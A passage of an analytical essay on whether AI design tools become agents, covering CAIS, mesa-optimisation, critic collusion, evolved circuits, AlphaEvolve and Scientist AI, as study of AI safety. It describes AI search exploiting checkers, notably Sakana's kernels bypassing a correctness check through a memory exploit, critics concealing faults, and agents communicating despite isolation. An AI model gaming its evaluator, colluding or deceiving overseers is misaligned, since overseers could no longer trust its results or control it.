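Selection for efficiency removes activity that isn't worth its cost, but it may still favour a general planner. If a specialised ventilator designer costs $2 million to train and $10 per run, and handles 1,000 requests, each request costs $2,010. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and $40 per run, but handles 100 million requests of every kind, each request costs $50. The general model is more efficient, even though most of its abilities are irrelevant to ventilators.

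Ngo anticipated this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), his response to Drexler's report. He argued that people use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do, and that if many AI services need similar abilities, it would probably be more efficient to combine them in one system. Ngo also doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his response, he had to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He expected powerful services to be hard to make safe individually, but weak ones to be hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

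A ventilator has some of these tangled dependencies. A larger battery makes the machine heavier, which affects who can carry it and therefore where a clinic can keep it. The service might work better if developers trained all its stages together. One participant in the discussion of Shah's summary proposed something similar, in which several services send error signals back to a shared language component. Shah broadly agreed that this was possible, but expected the shared representation to become harder for people to interpret. In the ventilator service, the readable specification might turn into a long list of numbers, and the staff would then no longer be able to use it to choose between battery life and price.

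Drexler replied in an email to Shah that integrated agents seem simpler and more efficient only because people picture their machinery as hidden inside a box. He also thought it was a mistake to treat flexible optimisation as the problem, because optimising a system for a bounded task normally constrains what it does. Shah agreed about the constraint but still expected integrated systems to replace modular ones once developers had enough data and computing power.

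Language models have largely borne out Shah and Ngo on this point. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later reassessment of the report, reads Drexler's model (Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS) as one in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task, though it allows that he may not have intended this. It argues that the report's main gap is its neglect of foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses.

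Drexler conceded much of this in a 2023 update. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one technology can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He wrote that general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought" and that people seemed likely to build them, even though AI services had made them less valuable. He also accepted that language models significantly weaken his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, though he did not think they settle the matter.

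The update goes through the 2019 report section by section but skips twelve sections, including the one on design services, as outside its focus or too broad and forward-looking. It therefore doesn't rework Drexler's main engineering example for language models. Drexler answers generally that a model with broad abilities can fill a narrow role. A general model could take in the ventilator specification, return a drawing and stop. But it would also have the information and skills to do other things, so the argument that selection has removed those abilities would no longer apply. Safety would depend on the limits around the model and on what its training had rewarded.

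### Planning inside a component

A component might also run its own search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish things that have been optimised from things that optimise. A bottle cap holds water in well because a person searched for a good design, but the cap doesn't search for anything. A neural network is usually like the cap. However, training may produce what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, which searches for outputs that suit an objective of its own.

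They expect it to arise when an internal search helps with the task. If so, selecting for efficiency won't remove it, because the search helps the component perform well. A network that tries several valve shapes internally before drawing one may well beat a network that draws the first shape it arrives at.

The internal objective may still differ from the one the developers used. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and its training score will be the same either way. In a later maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to head for red things will go to those objects instead of the door.

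Something similar could happen with the ventilator. If every simulated pressure sensor works perfectly, a component that learns to keep the patient's lung pressure steady will earn the same score as one that learns to keep the sensor reading steady. The two objectives also take the same amount of computing, so raising *w* in the selection formula doesn't separate them. They differ only when dust starts to clog the sensors. The second component might then propose a machine that holds the reading steady while the real pressure rises. An evaluator that measures lung pressure separately would catch this if the simulation included dust.

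This fault would produce a bad ventilator, not an attempt to take over the health service. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about inner optimisers whose objectives and search methods extend to the real world. They say the conditions under which inner optimisers arise are very poorly understood, and they leave open whether an internal search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective.

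Researchers have since found evidence of planning inside trained networks, including some that play games. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns, in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Others studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found internal states that encode the moves needed to solve it.

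According to *ParaScopes* (2025), some of the strongest evidence of planning in language models comes from circuit tracing, which follows how one part of a network's computation influences another. Researchers used it to show that a model plans while writing poems, and related work found that models can represent goal states that guide what they write. But a network may contain information about a future word without using it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that researchers can merely detect from information that affects the output when they alter it. It cites evidence that the location of Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan moves to the line break.

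The amount of planning varies. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. Models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not go on to use. A theoretical result in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) suggests how far planning could extend in larger networks. It describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that searches through a graph of connected points. With *k* layers, it can look ahead

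1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

steps, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten. The mathematics also shows that ordinary training can produce such a network if developers choose suitable worked examples.

So planning does arise in networks because it is useful, as Hubinger and colleagues expected. These findings are also compatible with Drexler's view that training fits a system to its task, since the chess network plans chess moves and the Sokoban agent plans pushes. But the researchers were looking for chess moves and pushes, so they probably would not have noticed planning about anything else. After his exchange with Drexler, Shah thought it reasonable to expect systems that specialise in bounded tasks and don't search for long-term plans, but he still worried about inner optimisers.

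### Approval models and critics

Drexler proposes to train models to predict what people would approve of, using news, fiction, law, history and other records of how people react to events. Developers could add examples by challenging the public to fool the model. The design service would use these predictions to fill in features that nobody requested, such as a casing that a nurse can disinfect, to drop designs with obviously unacceptable side effects, and to decide when to ask the staff a question. In 2023 Drexler observed that language models already provide models of human approval.

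Such a model can prevent many crude mistakes. If a cheap ventilator worked only by exhausting the patient, the model would presumably reject it. But as Drexler acknowledges, predicting how people would react to an outcome is different from predicting the outcome. If the simulator misses a toxic vapour from a new plastic, the approval model will assess the ventilator as if it gave off no such vapour.

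The more candidates a search examines, the more the approval model's errors matter. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is harmful but has features that the model scores as exceptionally good. A search through 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of including one. A search through a million will include about 100, and ranking designs by predicted approval will put them at the top. Using the model only to reject bad designs is safer, because an exceptionally high score then gives a design no advantage, but a harmful design that the model scores too highly will still pass.

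Drexler would add other critics to look for faults, with the same safeguards against collusion that he proposes for oracles. Collusion is easier when the participants are few and have similar histories, and when a partial conspiracy is enough. A design service can make it harder by using many critics with different histories and letting any one of them raise an alarm. If each of 20 critics has an 80% chance of missing or concealing a fault, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

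But if the critics are 20 copies of one model, they may all miss the same fault, and the chance could stay at 80%. The economic case for general models therefore works against the diversity that Drexler relies on. In his 2023 update, Drexler replies that developers can diversify models through training and prompting, and that communication between them is optional. Developers who choose to prevent communication still have to enforce that choice. The independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 test communicated even though they were supposed to be isolated.

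### Parts that form a loop

A group of components can push towards an outcome that none of them represents. Suppose nurses dislike loud alarms, so clinics order 20% more of any ventilator with a quiet one. The library weights each design in proportion to its orders, and the next generation of designs draws on the library according to those weights. If 1% of designs have quiet alarms at first, more than half will have them after 26 rounds. Some patients may die because nobody heard the alarm, although no component had the goal of selling ventilators or making their alarms quieter.

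This process is slow and blind, and a regulator who insists on a minimum volume can stop it. A loop that contains a planner could adapt to the regulator. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this possibility in the discussion of Shah's summary, asking what would stop a bounded planning service from answering a request to cure cancer with a plan that causes human extinction and deceives anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it, so people could look for them there. Dai answered that somebody in a hurry could remove the part of the service that makes plans readable, connect the service to a program that carries them out, and give the combined system internet access.

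Shah thought that even this would differ from the classic agent, because the system's aim would still depend on what somebody asked the planner to do. That difference helps if the person notices a problem and can still change the request. Drexler would divide cancer research among many systems that run experiments, model cells or compare proposals, rather than make a single broad request. People would oversee the investments and clinical trials.

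Someone or something still has to coordinate these systems. Ngo expected an overseer service with a broad understanding of the world to do this. It might need to run for a very long time to carry out and monitor complex plans. If training gave the overseer a goal of its own, the overseer could use the other services to pursue that goal. In the ventilator service, an overseer would decide how long to run the simulator and which critics to consult. If its reward depended on how many designs passed screening, it would learn to choose lenient critics. Shah replied that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. He and Ngo agreed that much depends on whether such work can be divided without losing too much performance.

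Drexler doesn't claim to have ruled these loops out. In his report, he warns that connected services could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and he calls for research that treats them as possible agents, along with research on better engineering. He sees "no bright line" between agents and non-agents, or between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. He also expects people to build AGI agents eventually unless somebody actively prevents it, and he considers systems deliberately built to maximise money particularly difficult to deal with.

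The people who make decisions between the stages are the remaining safeguard. Ngo expected competition to remove them. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and its separate AI services may merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Shah thought that people could stay involved without much disadvantage, just as he follows Google Maps but checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road. Ngo answered that this amounts to letting the AI run things while a person stands ready to stop it.

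In the ventilator service, the pressure to automate would be greatest at screening. The search for a design might take an hour, while a regulator might take a year to approve the result. A manufacturer that wanted to reach the clinics before its rivals would save far more time by automating the regulator's decision than by speeding up any other stage.

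## Design by search: evolved circuits and AlphaEvolve

Drexler's imagined ventilator service centers on a generate-and-test loop. Engineers have run such loops for decades, and some have produced designs that no person would have drawn. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses two early examples, both electronic circuits, to argue that a tool built around a powerful search may be less safe than it looks.

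### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how he evolved a circuit instead of designing it. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire, and limited the search to a corner of 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and which neighbours it took input from. The circuit had no clock, its cells reacted about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly, and many people thought the task was impossible.

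The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was

score = |*k*₁*A*₁ − *k*₂*A*₂|

where *A*₁ is the average output for the 1 kHz tone, *A*₂ is the average for the 10 kHz tone, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by mixing and mutating the current strings, with a preference for high scorers. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about two weeks.

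There are about 10⁵⁴² possible strings, and the search tried 250,000 of them, so it could succeed only by accumulating small improvements. Thompson had earlier used a score that registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and that search made no progress.

Even this simple score had a loophole. A wire running straight from input to output should score zero, but small quirks in the measurement gave it slightly more, and the search got stuck there. Thompson chose *k*₁ and *k*₂ to cancel the effect.

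By about generation 4,100 the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then froze as many cells as he could without changing its behaviour, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Several of the 32 had no wired path to the output. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet freezing that cell made the circuit perform much worse. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

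Designers deliberately rule this out by treating each cell as a logic gate, adding a clock and limiting how the parts interact. Otherwise, they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon on the chip. The search didn't need those equations because it only had to measure the output.

The score also didn't measure how reliably the circuit worked under other conditions. The circuit was reliable only within the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. Warming the chip with a light bulb, or opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, made it falter. When Thompson loaded it into another corner of the same chip, its score fell by 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed testing each future candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that the score would include reliability.

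### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a stranger result. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. The search could connect ten transistors in any way on a board of programmable switches, but it had none of the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

A transistor circuit almost never oscillates by chance, so Layzell rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search something to build on. For outputs above 60 Hz, the score was

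score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output and *f* is its average frequency over 20 samples spanning 2 milliseconds. *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and *k* is a constant. A steady 25 kHz signal scores 25,000*k* for its frequency. A signal that averages 20 kHz, with a lowest frequency 80% of its highest, scores 0.8 × 20,000*k* = 16,000*k*.

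Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the printed tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring formula did not take a signal's source into account, so a radio signal that stayed steady for two milliseconds scored as well as one the circuit generated itself.

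Other circuits depended on their surroundings in other ways. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Others didn't work without an oscilloscope attached. Bird and Layzell explain that, in earlier experiments, the oscilloscope had been attached while the circuits evolved, and they had come to use it as an electrical path to ground. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes this dependence by writing that evolved circuits "sensed whether the motherboard was being monitored with an oscilloscope", which sounds like a system that behaves differently when people are watching.

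Bird and Layzell also argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences a simulated circuit can respond to, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. So a search that scores its candidates in a simulator can exploit only what the simulator contains, including its mistakes. This restriction also excludes useful effects that nobody has modelled. When Layzell simulated his successful oscillators, with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real board, they failed to oscillate.

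### From surprising designs to dangerous ones

A search returns whatever satisfies its criterion, whether or not its makers had that in mind. Bostrom says today's searches are too weak for this to matter much, but a superintelligent one could go wrong in two ways. Its solution might be disastrous even if the system only reported it, which is the danger Yudkowsky saw in written plans. Or the system might plan how to carry out the search, and find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt.

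The circuits support the premise, but they also show how far a system can exploit its evaluator without being an agent. If somebody had switched off Layzell's computer, the search would have ended. No circuit could have scored higher by preventing this, and none could have enlisted a technician's help. One participant in the discussion at *Superintelligence 16* read Bostrom as saying that a strong enough search is more or less a goal, and asked whether the two are the same. In Layzell's case they differ in a way that matters for safety, because the search selected circuits that gave high readings when tested but had no procedure for keeping the tests going.

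Suppose the evaluator were a perfect simulation of the whole world and rewarded a reading of 25 kHz on a simulated meter. If the candidates were still switch settings for ten transistors, little would change, though the search might find better aerials. An evaluator this broad becomes dangerous when the range of candidates is broad too. If a candidate could be any message to the laboratory staff, one of them would persuade a technician to connect a signal generator to the meter, and that message would get the top score. The search would rank it first without having any aims about technicians. If the target were harder to achieve than a meter reading, the same search might rank a far more harmful message first.

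Random mutation would never find the message, though. There are 10⁶⁰ ways to string together 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and a message that almost persuades a technician still leaves the meter at zero. Thompson's threshold score failed because it also gave no credit for partial progress. Bostrom similarly argues that a machine would probably need a model of the world about as rich as a human adult's even to conceive of such plans. That was reassuring in 2014, but a modern language model could write a plausible message to the technician at the first attempt, and design tools now use language models to propose candidates.

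Bostrom's second worry, about a search that plans its own work, applies only if the options include actions that affect the AI itself. Armstrong's argument about tools becoming agents has the same limit. Thompson's chip settings included no such actions. Another participant in the *Superintelligence 16* discussion observed that if you pause an ordinary constraint solver, you can predict its next steps exactly, though not its eventual answer. The participant expected agents to arise only inside less transparent searches, such as those that use neural networks. That seems about right, and if so, the worry applies to whatever proposes the candidates rather than to the search loop.

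Bostrom concludes that it may be better to build agents on purpose, with their values in a known place where people can inspect them. This is a reasonable response to an opaque search, but a generate-and-test program already has such a place in its evaluator, a separate piece of code that defines success. Inspecting the evaluator may not be enough, as Layzell found, but an explicit agent's values would be no easier to get right.

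### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs in roughly the way Thompson evolved circuits. The main difference is that AlphaEvolve uses a language model to suggest improvements, instead of flipping bits at random as Thompson's computer did.

The user writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, and supplies a starting program with marks around the parts that may change. The starting program can be crude, as long as it runs. The system then repeats a loop:

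1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes a change, usually in the form "find this passage and replace it with that one".
4. The system applies the change and runs the evaluator on the new program.
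5. It stores the program in the database with its scores.

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The database keeps some lower-scoring programs along with the top scorers, because a search that always builds on its current best can get stuck. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, the ranking balances a program's score against diversity in features such as length and complexity, so a short program with a middling score may survive because it is the best of the short ones.

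One evaluation can take 100 hours of computing, so users can set shorter tests to run first. Running the full test on 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 hours. If a one-hour test first eliminated 95% of them, the total would fall to 6,000 hours, with 1,000 spent on the short tests and 5,000 on full tests of the remaining 50 candidates.

A search needs fewer attempts when its proposals are better. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions of samples from a small language model to evolve 10 or 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can evolve hundreds of lines. Novikov and colleagues found that it improves as the underlying language model improves.

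### Records, data centres and encrypted data

Matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in training neural networks, was one of AlphaEvolve's first tests. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, takes 64 multiplications by the school method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years. It improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all.

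| Matrices multiplied | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix. To multiply 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a program can apply it recursively, five levels deep, which takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer. Other methods need fewer than 49 for the 4 × 4 case but don't work on blocks. The University of Lille's catalogue of such algorithms now lists a 48-multiplication variant that avoids complex numbers.

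AlphaEvolve found the 48 multiplications indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for them. The program came from 15 successive changes to a standard optimisation routine. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded every number in a solution to the nearest whole or half number, so that a method that was only approximately correct could not pass as exact.

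On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Its engineering gains look smaller but are worth a lot of money. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been in use for over a year and recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, which would equal 7,000 extra machines in a fleet of a million. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported that AlphaEvolve also sped up an operation used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

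A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed a much wider range of uses. The system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. With its help, a neural network that plans power flow through electricity grids found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. In two days, it found better rules for managing a computer's cache (its store of recently used data), a job that had taken people months.

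Other groups have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *EPOCH* (2026) proposes rules for when a result from such a search counts as a discovery, with standards of evidence for each kind of claim. It leaves the checking to specialist programs in each field because no universal score for truth exists.

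### Four questions for a "coding agent"

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve an "evolutionary coding agent". The label fits the industry's usual sense of "agent", since AlphaEvolve runs language models and other programs for long stretches without supervision. A system can be an agent in that sense without choosing actions for their effects on the world.

The loop optimises the score that a user's evaluator gives to a program. For a matrix problem, the score depends only on arithmetic, not on how anybody uses the answer. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives the example of packing circles. The evolved code proposes where to put the centres, and a fixed checker calculates the radius, which is the score.

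The loop changes the programs in the database, and sometimes the wording of the prompts, but it does not train the language models. So within a run, no model is rewarded for what a program later does in a data centre. However, Gemini already has tendencies from its earlier training, and a score on a matrix problem provides little information about them. If a future model had goals of its own, it could in principle propose a scheduling rule that saved computing power and also did something else. The evaluator would measure only the saving, so somebody would have to read the code to find the rest. Google DeepMind says one advantage of the scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found is that people can read it.

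People decide whether to use the results, but they do not review each later action. After Google adopted the scheduling rule, the rule ran in the data centres without anyone approving each job. It can only assign work to machines, so the engineers could judge in advance what it was able to do.

AlphaEvolve is designed to test as many ideas as possible within a set computing budget. For many of the mathematical problems, each evolved program also had a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. The search ends when the computing budget runs out, and the loop has no way to request more.

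AlphaEvolve therefore counts against the claim that a very capable design tool must be an agent. It beat a record that mathematicians had failed to beat for half a century, using a loop with no goal beyond the evaluator's score. A defender of the claim could answer, with some justification, that this is a narrow kind of design. Novikov and colleagues say that problems requiring manual experiments are out of scope. A pump that needs a month on a test bench would be hard to evolve this way without a good simulator.

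AlphaEvolve also relies heavily on the people who use it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with the system, found that they spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scores that would steer it towards valid solutions. The experts understood much of what they wanted only after seeing what the search did with their first attempt to specify it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* points out that in mathematics, people must also turn the constructions into theorems, since AlphaEvolve does not prove anything.

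### Programs that beat the checker

Those months of work are partly meant to prevent loopholes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a report on using AlphaEvolve on many mathematical problems, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploits flaws in the checker instead of solving the problem.

It is easy to write a leaky checker by accident. Suppose a problem asks for a curve that never goes below zero between 0 and 1, and the checker tests the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The curve

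*y* = −sin²(10π*x*)

is exactly zero at all eleven points and below zero everywhere between them. It passes every test and fails the problem almost everywhere. A finer grid would catch this curve, but another curve would get through the finer grid. The reliable remedy is a checker that proves the condition for the whole interval.

A candidate that is a program, unlike one that is a curve, can interfere with the checker while the checker is running it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user looked through the published kernels and found that some were bogus. The system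 had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check.

An exploit of this kind can be very simple. For example, a checker might compute the right answer with a trusted program and leave it in memory. A kernel could then produce the right answer almost instantly by returning that block of memory, without doing any arithmetic. If the real calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the fake takes 0.1 milliseconds, the measured speedup is 100-fold. A search that ranks kernels by speed will put the fake kernel at the top and use it to generate new ones.

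Sakana admitted the fault within days. Its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), also said that the system could find other new exploits in the test tasks and that the company had strengthened its evaluation code. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), documented kernels that passed KernelBench, a widely used test, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduced a more robust test.

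The archive of about 30,000 kernels remained useful to other researchers once they had a way to screen it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called the standard library it was supposed to beat, the reviewers rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

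Sakana's result was easy for outsiders to doubt, because a hundredfold speedup on a common operation is hard to believe. A fake gain of 20% would have attracted less attention. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a method that doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious. It withholds a set of realistic tasks from the systems under study, then compares their scores on those tasks with the scores they were optimising. A program that is really faster should do well on both.

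Flawed checkers are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five tests of AI agents that work on the command line, and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. They propose hardening checkers with a loop in which a hacker looks for exploits and a fixer closes them.

Sakana's exploit looks like a small version of Bostrom's second worry, since the candidates were affecting the process that judged them. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a language model worked out the exploit or stumbled on it. The checker needs the same repair either way, but the difference matters for later exploits. Random mutation has to find each new loophole by chance, while a model that understands the checking code may be able to work out the next one. This makes it risky for a design service to let the component that proposes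 designs see or alter the evaluator, even if the service as a whole has no goals.

### Circuits for Google's chips

AlphaEvolve's most physical product so far is probably part of a chip. In 2025, it proposed a change that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the processors Google designs for AI. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 15 never produces a total above 30, which fits in five bits. If the circuit carries eight bits, three of them waste space and power.

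The output was a rewrite in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, not a finished chip. It had to pass verification, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. This case is unusually well suited to checking because the old circuit is a complete specification, and the new one must give the same output for every input. A computer can try all 65,536 combinations of two 8-bit inputs. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion a second, so engineers use mathematical proof instead.

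Verilog also prevents the tricks that made Thompson's circuit so hard to explain. It describes logic, so a candidate can't rely on stray coupling between cells that aren't wired together. This sacrifices some efficiency, but the circuit should work on every chip, not only the one where it evolved.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. AlphaEvolve runs its own search loop, but in the workflow Novikov and colleagues describe, a person still chooses the problem and writes the evaluator. An agent could take over both jobs, and companies have a reason to want one because experts spend months on that work.

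Google now offers AlphaEvolve to other businesses, including Substrate, a semiconductor manufacturer that used it to speed up simulations of how light prints patterns on chips. Customers have to supply their own evaluator, and most will not have a working circuit to compare AlphaEvolve's answers with.

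## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

AlphaEvolve improves only what a program can score, and for many engineering problems nobody can write that program. For example, whether a new bus battery will catch fire in its fifth hot summer depends on its chemistry, the factory and how drivers charge the bus. A system that could estimate the probability of a fire from everything people have measured and written would be a far more general evaluator than a scoring program. It would also be an oracle with a detailed model of people, which is dangerous if it has a stake in the effects of its answers.

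Scientist AI is the most developed current proposal for building an oracle that has no stake in outcomes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues outlined it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) added definitions and a theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The proposal bears mainly on the training claim, because it specifies a training method that should produce a very capable system without giving it goals.

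### Keeping intelligence and removing goals

The 2025 outline splits agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a fully conscious but completely paralysed person has intelligence but almost no affordances.

Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A program that reports its honest estimate of whether a battery cell is faulty has no such preference. But if its makers count every mistake on a faulty cell twice, the best report for a cell with a 40% chance of being faulty becomes

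(2 × 0.4) / (2 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 57%

The extra 17 points come from what the makers prefer and have no basis in the evidence.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI system needs all three ingredients to escape human control in most of the ways people worry about, so removing any one would prevent those escapes. Scientist AI removes goal-directedness and, as a second precaution, limits affordances to reporting probabilities. These measures do not address every danger of a design tool. The disinfectant that dissolved lead from old pipes caused harm even though neither the tool nor the staff had a harmful aim.

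### Turning claims into evidence

Suppose a bus company is considering E, a new electrolyte (the substance that carries charge inside a battery). Much of the available writing about E comes from people who want to sell it. A language model learns by predicting how such texts continue, and it may pick up the writers' aims along with their facts. Bengio and colleagues think this plausibly explains how current systems acquire human drives such as self-preservation.

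Scientist AI's developers would therefore label every text before training. By default, a sentence enters the dataset as a claim, with its source and date. Only direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements enter as facts. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The record is evidence that the company said so, but leaves open whether the product is safe. A sentence such as "I don't want to be switched off" is recorded as the fact that somebody wrote it, so the system learns to explain the sentence rather than produce more like it.

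Developers then train a neural network, the predictor, to approximate the Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from starting with initial beliefs, called the prior, and adjusting them according to how well each possibility explains the evidence:

P(stable | evidence) = P(evidence | stable) × P(stable) / P(evidence)

Suppose the prior gives E a 30% chance of being stable at high temperatures. The supplier then says it is stable, and an independent laboratory heats some cells without starting a fire.

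| Evidence | Chance of this evidence if E is stable | Chance of this evidence if E is unstable | Probability that E is stable, given all evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 30% |
| Supplier says E is stable | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Laboratory test starts no fire | 95% | 20% | 75% |

The supplier's statement is weak evidence that E is stable, because suppliers often praise unstable products too. Training a model only to continue text does less to make it account for this. If most documents about E call it stable, "stable" is the most likely next word.

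Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a dataset that covers much of human knowledge, but researchers have training objectives whose single best solution is the posterior. More computing power should bring the network closer to it, though the predictor may still be wrong. In this proposal, "honest" means that the predictor's answers depend on the prior, the data and the limits of the network, and never on the effects those answers would have.

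### Explaining, acting and refusing

A second component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes that might account for the records. Whenever a record contains a claim, the explainer has to include the possibility that the claim is true. It can add others, for example that the supplier tested only hand-picked cells. The predictor gives each possibility a probability and averages over them. If there is a 30% chance that the supplier picked the cells, and the risk of a fire is 10% in that case and 1% otherwise, the forecast is

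0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7%

The bus company can receive this explanation along with the number, so an engineer who knows the supplier can dispute the 30%.

Neither component acts on the world. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code, asks the questions, runs any searches or simulations, and decides what to do with the answers. Before it releases an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. It asks how probable some specified harm *H* would be if it released the answer, and how probable *H* would be if it said nothing. It then calculates

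Δ = logit P(*H* | released) − logit P(*H* | withheld)

where logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

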